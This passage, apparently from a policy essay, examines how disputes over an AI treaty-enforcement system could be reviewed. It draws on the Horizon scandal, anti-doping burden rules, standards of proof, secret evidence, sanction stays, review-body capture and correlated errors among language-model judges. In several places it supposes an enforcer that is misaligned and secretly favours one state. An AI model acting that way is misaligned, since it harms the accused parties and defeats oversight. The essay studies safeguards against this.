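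Parliament abandoned case-by-case review in 2024, when it quashed hundreds of convictions by statute. Ministers acknowledged that this would probably clear some guilty people, but preferred this to making innocent people wait years longer. The statute left out a government department's cases against about 100 subpostmasters, and reviews of these were still delayed in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that over 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion by 30 September 2026.

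It is hard to say how many convictions the presumption caused. The old section 69 might not have prevented them, since Fujitsu employees were willing to state in writing that the system was working properly. The more basic problem was that the organisation accusing the subpostmasters also controlled access to the evidence that could have cleared them. If an AI treaty presumed that the enforcer worked but let the operator withhold the logs, A would be in the same position as the subpostmasters.

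### Attempts to change the presumption

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption. It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, replied that both section 69 and the presumption were out of date.

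GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that by February 2026 a minister, Lord Stockwood, had promised to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion". That month, members of the House of Lords proposed reinstating section 69, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In March they proposed a narrower version, which would have removed the presumption but still let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. With these exceptions, courts would not have to examine the software behind every piece of routine prosecution evidence, such as a phone bill.

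Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, said the government preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. He added that France, Germany and India were all stricter about computer evidence and that their courts still functioned. Baroness Chakrabarti then withdrew the amendment, according to Hansard. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone could prove that a system had gone wrong without proper access to it, a problem that neither the old law nor the presumption solves well.

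The change had not been made by the autumn. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) does not list computer evidence on the agenda. The committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. If the same applies to computer evidence, new rules could give defendants better access to records but could not abolish the presumption. The next amendments, in the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October and did not change the part on hearsay evidence, although peers had discussed changing it. So the presumption still seems to apply seven years after the Horizon judgment.

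American judges are considering the opposite approach. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) set out a proposed Rule 707, under which a party offering machine-generated evidence without an expert would have to meet the reliability test that applies to experts. The party would have to show that the output was probably based on sufficient data and produced by a reliable method, reliably applied. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The committee reviewed the proposal again in May 2026 (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

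The American test would suit an enforcer's first months, when there is little evidence of how well it works. Later, having to prove its general reliability again in every case would mostly help states that want delay.

### How anti-doping tribunals shift the burden

The World Anti-Doping Code, which most international sports follow, presumes that accredited laboratories analyse and store samples according to an international standard. Under Article 3.2.2, an athlete can rebut the presumption by showing that the laboratory departed from the standard in a way that could reasonably have caused the positive result. The anti-doping organisation must then prove that the departure did not cause it.

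The athlete must show that the departure probably happened, but need only show that it could reasonably have caused the result. The organisation must prove that the departure did not cause the result to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the tribunal, a standard the Code places above a balance of probabilities and below proof beyond reasonable doubt. The higher standard for the organisation is sensible because it and its laboratory know far more about the test than the athlete does.

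The British runner Diane Modahl made an argument of this kind before the Code existed. In 1994 she tested positive for testosterone after a race in Lisbon. Her sample had been left unrefrigerated, and her experts showed that bacteria could have produced testosterone in it. An appeal panel cleared her in 1995. She did not have to prove exactly what had happened in the bottle, which probably nobody could have done.

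The 2009 edition of the Code added the requirement that the departure "could reasonably have caused" the result. Under the first edition, from 2003, any departure was enough to shift the burden. In 2005 the Spanish cyclist Iñigo Landaluze tested positive for testosterone. The same analyst had worked on both his original and backup samples, which the laboratory standard forbade. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears international appeals, cleared him in 2006 because cycling's governing body could not prove that the overlap had not caused the result. The overlap weakened an independent check, but it is hard to see how it could have put testosterone in the urine.

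The American cyclist Floyd Landis had less success contesting a drug test, even though the laboratory had made a real error. He lost his 2006 Tour de France title after testing positive for testosterone. In 2007 an arbitration panel disregarded the laboratory's first test because the laboratory had broken the rules, but it upheld his ban based on a separate carbon isotope test. Landis later admitted to years of doping, although he still denied using testosterone in that race.

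Article 3.2.2 covers mistakes in carrying out a procedure, so it would not help an accused party if the procedure itself was unsound. A different part of the Code allowed the Estonian skier Andrus Veerpalu to escape a ban in 2013, because skiing's governing body could not show that the cut-off for a positive growth hormone test was reliable. The tribunal still thought there were many signs that he had used the hormone. An enforcer could follow its instructions perfectly while using a badly chosen cut-off or pursuing the wrong aim, so a treaty would have to let A challenge the method as well.

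### Why harmless faults should not count

Suppose an enforcer has logged 10,000 decisions, such as whether to trust a satellite image or how to classify a chip, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of containing a harmless glitch. The log would contain about ten glitches on average, and an accused state that could search all of it would almost certainly find at least one (the chance that there are none is about 1 in 22,000). If any defect were enough to shift the burden of proof, nearly every accused state could shift it.

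Finding a glitch also hardly changes the probability that A breached the treaty, because a guilty state that searches the log will find one about as often as an innocent state will.

Limiting the search to decisions that affected A's case would help. If the finding drew on 200 of the 10,000 decisions, the chance of at least one harmless glitch among them would be about 18%. But a glitch in A's own file could still be as minor as a misspelled place name, so the treaty's test should be whether the defect could have changed the finding.

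The word "could" has to be read sensibly, because a clever lawyer can always construct a chain of events in which a misspelled name changes a verdict. But if A had to prove that the defect did change the finding, it would need to understand the enforcer better than the operator does. The Code's "could reasonably have caused" is a good compromise. A would have to describe a plausible route from the defect to the finding, and the operator could answer by correcting the defect and running the enforcer again.

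Defects that are harmless individually may be material together. Suppose A's computing power was estimated at 150 units, but one bug had raised that estimate by 20% and another by 30%. Correcting only the first bug would lower the estimate to about 125, and correcting only the second would lower it to about 115, both over the cap of 100. Correcting both would lower it to about 96. Reviewers should therefore correct all the known defects at once, then check which ones mattered.

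Harmless glitches are still worth recording. If their rate rises from 0.1% to 1% after an update, something may have gone wrong that will eventually affect a finding.

### When to lift a sanction

Reviewers will often have to act on a probability. Let p be the chance that A's finding rests on a material defect, and assume for simplicity that any such finding is false. Let S be the loss from lifting a correct sanction and W the loss from enforcing a defective finding.

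Lifting the sanction does harm only if the finding was correct, so the expected loss is (1 − p)S. Keeping it does harm only if the finding was defective, so the expected loss is pW. Lifting is better when pW > (1 − p)S. Rearranged, this means that p has to exceed the threshold

p* = S/(S + W)

If S is three times W, p* is 3/4, or 75%, so the reviewers should keep the sanction unless they are fairly confident that the finding was defective. This might apply if the sanction were a small fine and the forbidden model were very dangerous. If W is fifty times S, p* is 1/51, or about 2%. This might apply if the sanction were the destruction of A's data centres and the alleged breach were minor.

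In the earlier illustration with 1,000 findings, the chance of a material defect was about 2.2% once a state had complained. A complaint alone is therefore enough to pass the 2% threshold, before anyone looks at the evidence. If reviewers followed the formula, they would release all 902 states that complained, 882 of which were guilty.

Even a finding that nobody disputed would fail the test, however, because the chance of a defect in any finding was 2% and the exact threshold is 1.96%. If a mistaken sanction is fifty times as harmful as a missed one, this enforcer is not reliable enough to impose that sanction by itself. The parties should require inspectors to confirm the breach first, or choose a milder sanction.

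They should also include in S, the loss from releasing A on its word, breaches by other states that expect the same treatment. If an accusation alone could lift sanctions, every guilty state would make one, and the sanctions would soon deter nobody. Counting these breaches raises S and so raises the threshold.

The next table applies the formula to the earlier example, including an audit that catches 80% of defects and gives a false alarm in 5% of cases without a defect.

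| What the reviewers know | Chance of a material defect | Lift the sanction if W is more than |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcer made a finding | 2% | 49 times S |
| The accused state complained | 2.2% | 44 times S |
| The audit found nothing | 0.5% | about 210 times S |
| The audit found a defect | 27% | about 2.8 times S |
| Two unrelated audits found a defect | 85% | about 0.2 times S |

A and its accusers will disagree about S and W. A will describe the sanction as ruinous, and its rivals will describe the breach as a threat to humanity. The parties should therefore agree on a threshold for each type of sanction when they write the treaty, before they know who will be accused. They might not be able to put a number on either loss, but they could probably agree that destroying a data centre requires more certainty than locking its chips.

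### Inspecting the system without releasing the state

The formula compares only two options, keeping the sanction and lifting it. Reviewers can also keep A's sanction in place while they inspect the whole enforcer, which requires much less evidence because an unnecessary inspection does little harm.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an inspection costs 1 and has a 50% chance of finding a defect if one exists. An undetected defect would do 200 worth of damage through false findings against many states. The inspection is worthwhile if p × 0.5 × 200 exceeds 1, so p must be above 1%. A complaint with p at 2.2% would justify the inspection, but not lifting a sanction whose threshold was 75%.

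One thorough inspection of the system could serve all 902 complaints, and reviewers would need another only after an update or when someone produced new evidence. This would also weaken a common reason for dismissing true complaints, which is the fear, shared by the Post Office, that admitting a fault in one case would threaten all the others.

If the inspectors find a defect, the reviewers should identify every finding it could have changed, including those no state has contested. A bug in the software that reads electricity records would not affect a case that inspectors had proved by finding the forbidden model. The Court of Appeal made the same distinction when it dismissed three Horizon appeals in 2021. Misalignment is harder to confine to particular cases. Evidence that the enforcer favoured State B would cast doubt on every finding in which B had an interest, and someone else would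 need to decide those cases again.

Parliament's 2024 decision shows what happens when this sorting comes too late. After two decades, records had disappeared and some of the convicted had died, so clearing everyone was probably the least bad choice. A treaty could not easily do that. If it cancelled 1,000 findings to clear 20 wronged states, it would also clear 980 violators, some of which might still be running the forbidden data centres.

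### From reasonable grounds to fully conclusive evidence

Legal systems rarely express standards of proof as percentages, but the formula shows what percentages they imply. Sanctioning A makes sense when the chance that the finding is correct exceeds W/(S + W). If the two losses are equal, this threshold is 50%, the ordinary civil standard. If punishing the innocent is ten times as bad as freeing the guilty, as the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone's ratio suggests, the threshold is about 91%.

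The percentages in this table are rough illustrations, and judges would dispute them.

| Standard | Where it applies | Illustrative chance that the accusation is true | Implied loss from a wrongful sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | UN and OPCW fact-finding | 40% | 0.7 times S |
| Balance of probabilities | Most civil cases | just over 50% | equal to S |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Some serious American civil cases | 75% | 3 times S |
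| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal trials | 95% | 19 times S |

Weaker proof is acceptable when someone must make another decision before an accusation leads to a penalty. The OPCW's investigators needed only reasonable grounds to attribute the Douma attack to the Syrian air force, because their report did not itself punish anyone. When the IAEA concluded in 2011 that a building Israel had bombed in Syria was "very likely" an undeclared nuclear reactor, its Board still had to vote on what to do. An enforcer that triggered sanctions automatically would therefore have to meet a higher standard of proof before accusing anyone.

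The International Court of Justice can demand far stronger proof. In 2007, when Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide, the court said that charges of exceptional gravity against a state require "fully conclusive" evidence. It held that Serbia had not committed genocide but had failed to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica. To establish that failure, the court required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

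Another case arose after the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 in retaliation for a missile strike on an American-flagged tanker near Kuwait. The court decided in 2003 that the evidence pointed towards Iran but was not enough to prove that Iran had fired the missile, so the United States could not use the strike to justify its attack. A state that punishes another on the basis of an enforcer's finding might have to meet a similar standard of proof.

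An AI treaty that required conclusive evidence of a breach would rarely be enforceable, because most evidence of a secret training run is indirect. But that standard might suit an irreversible sanction. Clear and convincing evidence seems enough for locking chips, and reasonable grounds would be enough for an inspection.

The parties should also avoid holding A's accusation to the strictest standard of proof. If A argues that misalignment is a grave charge, the operator could reply that grave charges need conclusive proof. A would then lose every time, because no audit can prove what an enforcer was aiming at. A is also trying to avoid a penalty, not impose one, so it should only have to show enough doubt to make the sanction unjustified. That may require much less than proving that the enforcer is disloyal.

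### A burden that moves between the parties

The anti-doping rule could be adapted for an enforcer, but the operator should have to hand over its records before it benefits from the presumption that the enforcer works. There was no such requirement in the Horizon cases, and the accused had to find a fault in a system whose fault log somebody else held.

| Step | Who carries the burden | What it must do | What happens if it fails |
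|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Operator | Produce the signed inputs, the log and the exact version of the enforcer within days | The presumption lapses, and the breach must be proved by evidence from outside the enforcer |
| Defect | State A | Show that a defect probably occurred and could reasonably have changed the finding | The finding stands |
| Effect | Operator | Provide clear and convincing evidence that the defect did not change the finding | The reviewers set the finding aside and the case is decided again |

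Suppose A's engineers discover that the enforcer counted 6,000 chips twice. The operator has already produced the log, so A only has to show that the double counting probably happened and that it could have pushed the estimate over the cap. The operator then removes the duplicate chips and repeats the calculation. A wins if the corrected estimate is under the cap, and the operator wins if it is still over.

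A rerun may be impossible because the operator has lost part of the original file. The operator could then rely on inspectors who found the forbidden model. Without such evidence, it would lose because it carries the burden of proof at that step. This gives the operator a strong reason to look after its records.

A claim of misalignment fits less well, since there may be no faulty entry for A to identify. A could instead rely on a pattern of decisions that favoured B, or on an audit that found the same disloyalty twice. A should also have to explain why B would benefit from this finding. The operator would then have to support the finding with evidence or analysis that did not come from the enforcer, because rerunning a disloyal system would only repeat its decision.

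Even if A succeeds, it has not proved that it obeyed the treaty. The reviewers would be setting aside a finding that nobody could trust. If inspectors later found the hidden data centre, a new finding should be possible, as long as it rested on evidence the defect had not affected.

### Secret evidence and missing records

The operator may not be able to produce the whole file because some of it came from another state's spies. Suppose State B gave the enforcer a recording of an intercepted phone call and refuses to let A hear it, since A would then learn which phones B is tapping. A cannot answer evidence it has never seen, but without such evidence the enforcer might never catch a careful violator.

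European courts faced this problem in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the European Union froze after the UN listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda. The EU's highest court ruled in 2008 that the EU had violated his rights, partly by not telling him the evidence against him. In a second case, in 2013, it accepted that security might justify keeping some material from him, but the judges had to see the material themselves and consider whether he could have a summary of it. The court also required enough evidence for at least one of the reasons for listing him, and found that none of them had it.

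British courts sometimes appoint special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who can read the secret file and argue for the accused. Once they have read it, they generally can't discuss it with the person they represent. In 2009 Britain's highest court held that suspects under severe restrictions must still be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. A special advocate for A, for example, could not tell whether an intercepted voice belonged to a real official without asking someone in A's government.

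Reviewers could reduce the problem by rerunning the enforcer without the intercepted call to see whether it still found a breach. If it did, and inspectors or lawyers confirmed that the remaining evidence was enough, A would not need to hear the call. If the finding depended on the call, B would have to let A see at least a useful summary or accept that the enforcer could not use the call. Reviewers should run this test without telling A the result in advance, because A might otherwise learn how much its rivals know.

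A party may also withhold records simply because they would damage its case. Judges can then draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. International courts have been cautious about doing so. After mines in Albanian waters killed more than 40 British sailors in 1946, Britain sued Albania but refused on grounds of secrecy to show the International Court of Justice certain naval orders. The court drew no conclusion from the refusal. In the Bosnian case, Serbia had blacked out parts of the minutes of its Supreme Defence Council, and the court declined to order it to produce the full text. One dissenting judge thought that ordering it might have changed the outcome.

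In the Albanian case, the court said that a victim state may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when the other state has exclusive control of the territory, provided the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt. It concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, because Albania watched that coast closely. Inspectors who could not enter A's building might similarly argue from its electricity use and chip deliveries.

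An AI treaty could be firmer than the court, because it could list in advance the records that must be produced. If the operator failed to produce a log the treaty required it to keep, reviewers should assume the missing log would have supported A's account of the defect. If A refused to open its data centre, they should assume an inspection would have supported the allegation of a breach. A refusal to hand over something the treaty did not mention, such as military plans, would be much weaker evidence, because innocent states keep secrets too.

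Reviewers should also limit the inference to what the missing record could have shown. If the operator lost the log for one afternoon, this does not suggest that the enforcer had been disloyal for years. An accidental loss is less suspicious than a deletion, but it leaves A with the same problem. In both cases, reviewers can leave the burden of proof on whoever should have kept the record, and they can reserve a separate penalty for deliberate destruction.

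Russia's anti-doping laboratory shows why the penalty for destroying evidence needs to be substantial. By the time Russia gave investigators the laboratory's data in January 2019, someone had deleted or altered some of it, which damaged possible cases against many athletes. The Court of Arbitration for Sport later imposed two years of sanctions on Russian sport, half of what the World Anti-Doping Agency had sought. If the penalty for destroying evidence of a forbidden training run were lighter than the penalty for the run itself, A would have a good reason to destroy the evidence.

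### Whether sanctions continue during the review

A long review may in practice settle the dispute before any ruling. If sanctions stop when A files its claim, A can use the time to finish training its model, and a later ruling cannot undo the training. If sanctions continue, an innocent A may permanently lose contracts and researchers.

Investment arbitration initially protects the losing side. When a state asks ICSID to annul an award and requests a stay of enforcement, the stay takes effect immediately and lasts until the annulment committee decides whether to continue it. The committee can attach conditions. In 2007 a tribunal ordered Argentina to pay about $128 million to Sempra Energy, an American company. The committee said it would continue the stay if Argentina put $75 million in an escrow account held by a neutral third party. Argentina did not, so the committee lifted the stay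 in August 2009. In June 2010 it annulled the award.

The committee was not necessarily inconsistent, because it had to decide about the stay before it had finished considering the award. A debtor can also get money back if the creditor has collected too early. The harm from sanctions that cut off computing power is harder to compensate, but a condition would work well there too. A could keep some of its chips running during the review if inspectors could monitor them.

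The World Trade Organization shows how a suspension can become permanent. A panel first decides a trade dispute, and its report has no binding force while an appeal is pending. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, but the United States blocked new appointments to it, complaining that its members had exceeded their powers. The body lost its quorum in December 2019 and its last member a year later. A losing government can still keep a panel's report from becoming binding by filing an appeal that nobody can hear.

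Indonesia did this in December 2022, after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore in a case brought by the European Union. The United States appealed several rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs in the same way. More than two dozen disputes have ended up in this position. Some governments, including the EU and China, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but that does not help against a government that has not joined. An AI treaty that suspended sanctions until a review was complete would give every guilty state a reason to keep the review body from working.

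Anti-doping rules take the opposite approach for many substances and suspend the athlete before a full hearing. Officials can change race results later, but they cannot give an athlete another chance at an Olympics missed because of a laboratory error. Tribunals can therefore lift some suspensions and hear urgent cases within days. A false finding that stopped A's hospitals from using a computing service would deserve a review at least as fast.

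What should happen to the sanction during a review depends on how likely the finding is to be defective and whether the sanction can be reversed. In this illustration, the review takes six months, and suspending the sanction until it ends causes a loss of 6 if the finding is correct. Destroying A's chips prevents that loss but causes a loss of 500 if the finding is defective. Locking the chips causes a loss of 60 if the finding is defective, and still leaves a loss of 1 if it is correct because A may have other chips.

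| What happens during the review | Expected loss at a 2.2% chance of a defect | Expected loss at a 27% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the chips immediately | 11.1 | 133 |
| Suspend the sanction | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Lock the chips | 2.3 | 16.7 |

At 2.2%, when A has only complained, locking the chips is the best of these choices. At 27%, after an audit has found a defect, unlocking them while the reviewers finish is better. Locking and unlocking are equally good at about 7.7%. Destroying the chips is worse than locking them at both 2.2% and 27%, because the reviewers can still order locked chips destroyed later if the treaty allows it.

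The reviewers could also suspend part of a sanction. If A's chips run both hospitals and AI laboratories, inspectors might unlock the hospital computers and keep the rest locked. A should be able to ask for this immediately, without first showing any defect, because the request concerns avoidable harm, not A's guilt.

A reversible sanction needs a deadline. Without one, a temporary lock could last for years while the locked chips lose value. The rule for what happens at the deadline matters as much as its length. If all sanctions ended after 90 days, A would stall for 90 days, but if they all continued, the operator would have no reason to hurry.

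The treaty could instead make each side bear the delay it causes. If the operator did not produce its logs by the deadline, the chips would be unlocked. If A did not let inspectors into the building, the chips would stay locked. If both did what the treaty required but the review body was slow, a back-up panel named in advance could have 30 days to decide whether to extend the lock. If that panel also failed to act, the lock should end, but the claim should remain open and inspectors should stay at the data centre so that A would not be free to resume a hidden training run.

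## Review bodies and how they could be captured

Rules on proof and deadlines protect State A only if the people who apply them are independent. A party with a stake in the verdict can capture the reviewers without bribing them, by choosing who they are, paying their salaries, limiting what they see or giving them a reason to want its approval.

### How a party could gain control

Appointments are the most direct way to capture a review body. If A and the enforcer's operator each choose one reviewer, each will look for someone sympathetic, and the members they choose jointly will decide most cases. This arrangement can work while everyone knows which way the two appointees lean, but an appointee may also secretly pass information to whoever chose them. A state can even get what it wants by keeping seats empty, as the United States did at the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body.

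A large contributor to a review body's budget can also influence it. In 2002 the United States, which paid about a fifth of the OPCW's budget, campaigned to remove its director-general, José Bustani, accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was that he had tried to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. Member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The following year a tribunal that hears employment cases from international organisations ruled the dismissal unlawful, partly because it threatened the independence of international officials, but he had already lost the job. An AI treaty could require the parties to pay several years' contributions in advance, so that none of them could cut the budget in response to a verdict.

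Even honest, well-funded reviewers may see only what the operator shows them. If they need its goodwill to get more logs, they have a reason to soften their criticism. They may also need the builder's engineers to explain the logs, because those engineers will know the enforcer best, but the engineers have a reason to protect their employer. The treaty could require the builder to train outside engineers before the enforcer enters service. A's experts should also be present whenever the builder explains a record to the reviewers.

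Reviewers may also be thinking about their next job. AI companies pay far more than international organisations do, and a reviewer who hopes to work for the company that built the enforcer has a reason not to embarrass that company. The OPCW normally limits staff to seven years, which keeps them from becoming entrenched but means that many inspectors will later need work from their own governments. Banning reviewers from working for the builder or the governments in the case for two years afterwards would help, if the treaty fund paid them during that time. Some good engineers would still refuse these terms.

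A less obvious way to capture a review body is through its software. Whoever supplies the AI models that search and summarise the logs could influence what the reviewers notice.

### The Croatia–Slovenia arbitration

Croatia and Slovenia, both part of Yugoslavia until 1991, could not agree on their land border or on how to divide the Bay of Piran, Slovenia's outlet to the Adriatic. In December 2008 Slovenia began holding up Croatia's talks to join the European Union because of the dispute. It relented after the two prime ministers agreed in November 2009 to let five arbitrators draw the border. The governments jointly chose three of the arbitrators, including the tribunal's president, the French judge Gilbert Guillaume. Slovenia appointed Jernej Sekolec, and Croatia appointed Budislav Vukas.

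The arbitrators heard the case in June 2014 and began to deliberate in private. In April 2015 Slovenia's foreign minister reportedly said on television that he had "unofficial information" about part of the outcome. Croatia complained, and Slovenia replied that it had no informal channel to the tribunal. The tribunal reminded both sides that the rules forbade private contact with arbitrators, and later set a date for its award.

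On 22 July, Croatian and Serbian newspapers published recordings of two phone calls between Sekolec and Simona Drenik, who represented Slovenia in the case. The tribunal's *Partial Award* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2016) quotes from them. Sekolec had told Drenik how other arbitrators seemed to be leaning. The two had planned for him to raise a point over dinner with the arbitrator Bruno Simma, who might then put it to the others as his own. Drenik had also offered to prepare documents for Sekolec to present, and suggested creating the files on his computer so that he would be listed as their author. The newspapers did not explain who had recorded the calls or why the recordings had taken more than six months to appear.

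Sekolec and Drenik resigned within days. Slovenia apologised but wanted the case to continue, and replaced Sekolec with Ronny Abraham, the president of the International Court of Justice. On 30 July Croatia declared that Slovenia's breach entitled it to end the arbitration agreement. Vukas resigned the same day and said that his country's withdrawal clearly required him to. Abraham resigned within a week of his appointment. Slovenia declined to choose anyone else, so Guillaume filled both empty seats in September with a Norwegian ambassador, Rolf Einar Fife, and a Swiss professor, Nicolas Michel.

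The new tribunal asked both governments about any other leaks. Croatia did not answer and stayed away from a hearing in March 2016. That June the tribunal ruled unanimously that Slovenia had broken the agreement but that the arbitration would continue. It held that it had the power to decide whether the agreement was still in force, because otherwise any state could escape an arbitration just by announcing that it was over.

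The tribunal then considered how much damage Sekolec had done. It found that the two documents he had submitted contained no facts or arguments missing from the official record. One of the documents had never reached the other arbitrators. The tribunal said it would ignore the views of the members who had resigned and reconsider the whole case, and it offered to consider another hearing. Slovenia had to advance the money for the extra costs.

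It helped that the leak came out before the border tribunal made its award. In February 2015 a Paris court annulled an award in favour of the businessman Bernard Tapie because one arbitrator had hidden his ties to Tapie and dominated his colleagues. That tribunal had already finished its work and could no longer repair the award. It also helped that the border tribunal could replace the people at fault. In the 1950s an arbitration between Britain and Saudi Arabia over the Buraimi oasis collapsed when three of the five arbitrators resigned, leaving only the two whose conduct was in question.

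The repair was still incomplete. Guillaume, Simma and Vaughan Lowe, three of the five members who decided whether Sekolec had influenced the proceedings, had deliberated with him for about a year. His documents could not show what he had said in private. The tribunal pointed out that its members knew the evidence well and that Vukas had been there to put his own views. These points are reasonable, but outsiders can't verify that Sekolec had no effect. The Croatian Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs' *Press release on Arbitral Tribunal's decision* (2016) called the ruling a missed opportunity to restore confidence in the tribunal's independence. Five new arbitrators would have been more convincing, although they would have needed time to learn the case.

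Croatia's complaint was true but convenient. A few weeks before the recordings appeared, it had told the tribunal that it feared an unfavourable award. Zoran Milanović, prime minister at the time, later called the withdrawal one of his favourite decisions and said that Slovenia had blackmailed Croatia into the arbitration. The leak was a good reason to demand a new tribunal, but Croatia wanted to end the arbitration. An AI treaty should therefore state in advance that a captured panel will be replaced and that the accused remains bound by the proceedings.

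In June 2017 the tribunal gave Slovenia most of the bay and direct access to the sea, according to Law360's *Slovenia edges out Croatia in territorial arbitration*. Croatia rejected the award. Slovenia then sued Croatia at the EU's highest court, which ruled in 2020 that it had no jurisdiction.

### What made pollution auditors more honest

Nobody can measure how far Sekolec swayed his colleagues, but there is experimental evidence on what happens when auditors stop depending on the businesses they audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked for two years with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

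Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. An auditor could lose its licence for a false report and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, but the plants chose and paid the auditors. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, while plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

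The researchers randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- A lottery decided which auditor went to which plant.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges', and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

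Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges' measurements showed that only 41% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance, and the new system cut this by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting better people. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the highest readings.

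Some false reporting continued under the new system, with 39% of the auditors' particle readings still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell which mattered most. They argue that the changes support one another. Without repeat visits, for example, plants could pay the auditors on the side, and without a lottery, auditors could still win business by being lenient.

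Gujarat's regulator made random assignment of auditors compulsory in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network that Duflo co-founded. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* says the new rules also require someone to double-check the auditors' work.

An AI treaty could copy much of this. A lottery could assign laboratories and engineers to each malfunction claim, and a common fund could pay them. Checking a random fifth of the work would be less useful, though, because a corrupt laboratory might falsify only the result that decided A's case. The chance that somebody would repeat that test would be 20%, compared with an 89% chance of repeating at least one of ten falsified tests. A second laboratory should therefore repeat every test that could decide a case.

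Accuracy bonuses would also be harder to arrange. The colleges could check the auditors by measuring the same smoke, but nobody can measure an enforcer's loyalty directly. Reviewers could instead earn bonuses on practice systems with planted faults, where somebody knows the right answer.

### Choosing a panel by lottery

A lottery can also choose the people who judge the claim. Suppose interested parties control a fifth of a large roster of experts, and a five-member panel decides by majority. The chance that at least three members are captured is

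10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵

or about 5.8%. A panel of fifteen would need eight captured members, and the chance of that is about 0.4%. The table, which uses invented shares, shows how much depends on the roster.

| Share of the roster that is captured | Captured majority on a panel of 5 | Captured majority on a panel of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
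| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |

If most of the experts on the roster are captured, a larger panel drawn from it is more likely to have a captured majority. The roster could easily end up this way if each government nominated the same number of experts and most of the governments belonged to one alliance. Each side should be able to strike some names before the draw. The draw also has to be fair. Every party could submit a sealed random number, so that the combined result would be unpredictable as long as one party was honest.

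Requiring more than a simple majority makes a false claim harder to uphold but also makes a true one easier to block. If upholding A's claim took four votes out of five, the chance that A's friends could uphold it on their own would fall from 5.8% to 0.7%. But any two captured members could then block a true claim, and with a fifth of the roster captured, the chance of drawing at least two is 26%.

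All these figures assume that members are captured independently of one another. That is doubtful in a field where many experts trained at the same few universities and worked for the same few companies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one employer or one piece of software sways the whole panel, and that if this doesn't happen, each member has a separate 11% chance of being captured. Each member's overall chance is still about 20%, but the chance of a captured majority is now about 11% on a panel of five and 10% on a panel of fifteen. Adding ten members therefore lowers the risk by only about one percentage point.

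The treaty could limit how many panel members have worked for the same company or trained in the same laboratory. Such a limit would shrink an already small pool of candidates, but it would protect the panel from capture better than adding seats would.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

Panel members with nothing else in common might still all use similar AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the more accurate models tended to share mistakes even when different companies had built them.

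Shared mistakes greatly reduce the value of a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth with the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had an r of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. However many similar models joined the panel, it would never be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

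Kohli's questions asked whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. Some of those answers are debatable, and the models are no longer the latest, but studies from the past few months support the same conclusion. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and neither different model families nor different styles of instruction removed the shared errors. Adding copies of the same model helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that using five copies of a small Qwen3 model instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

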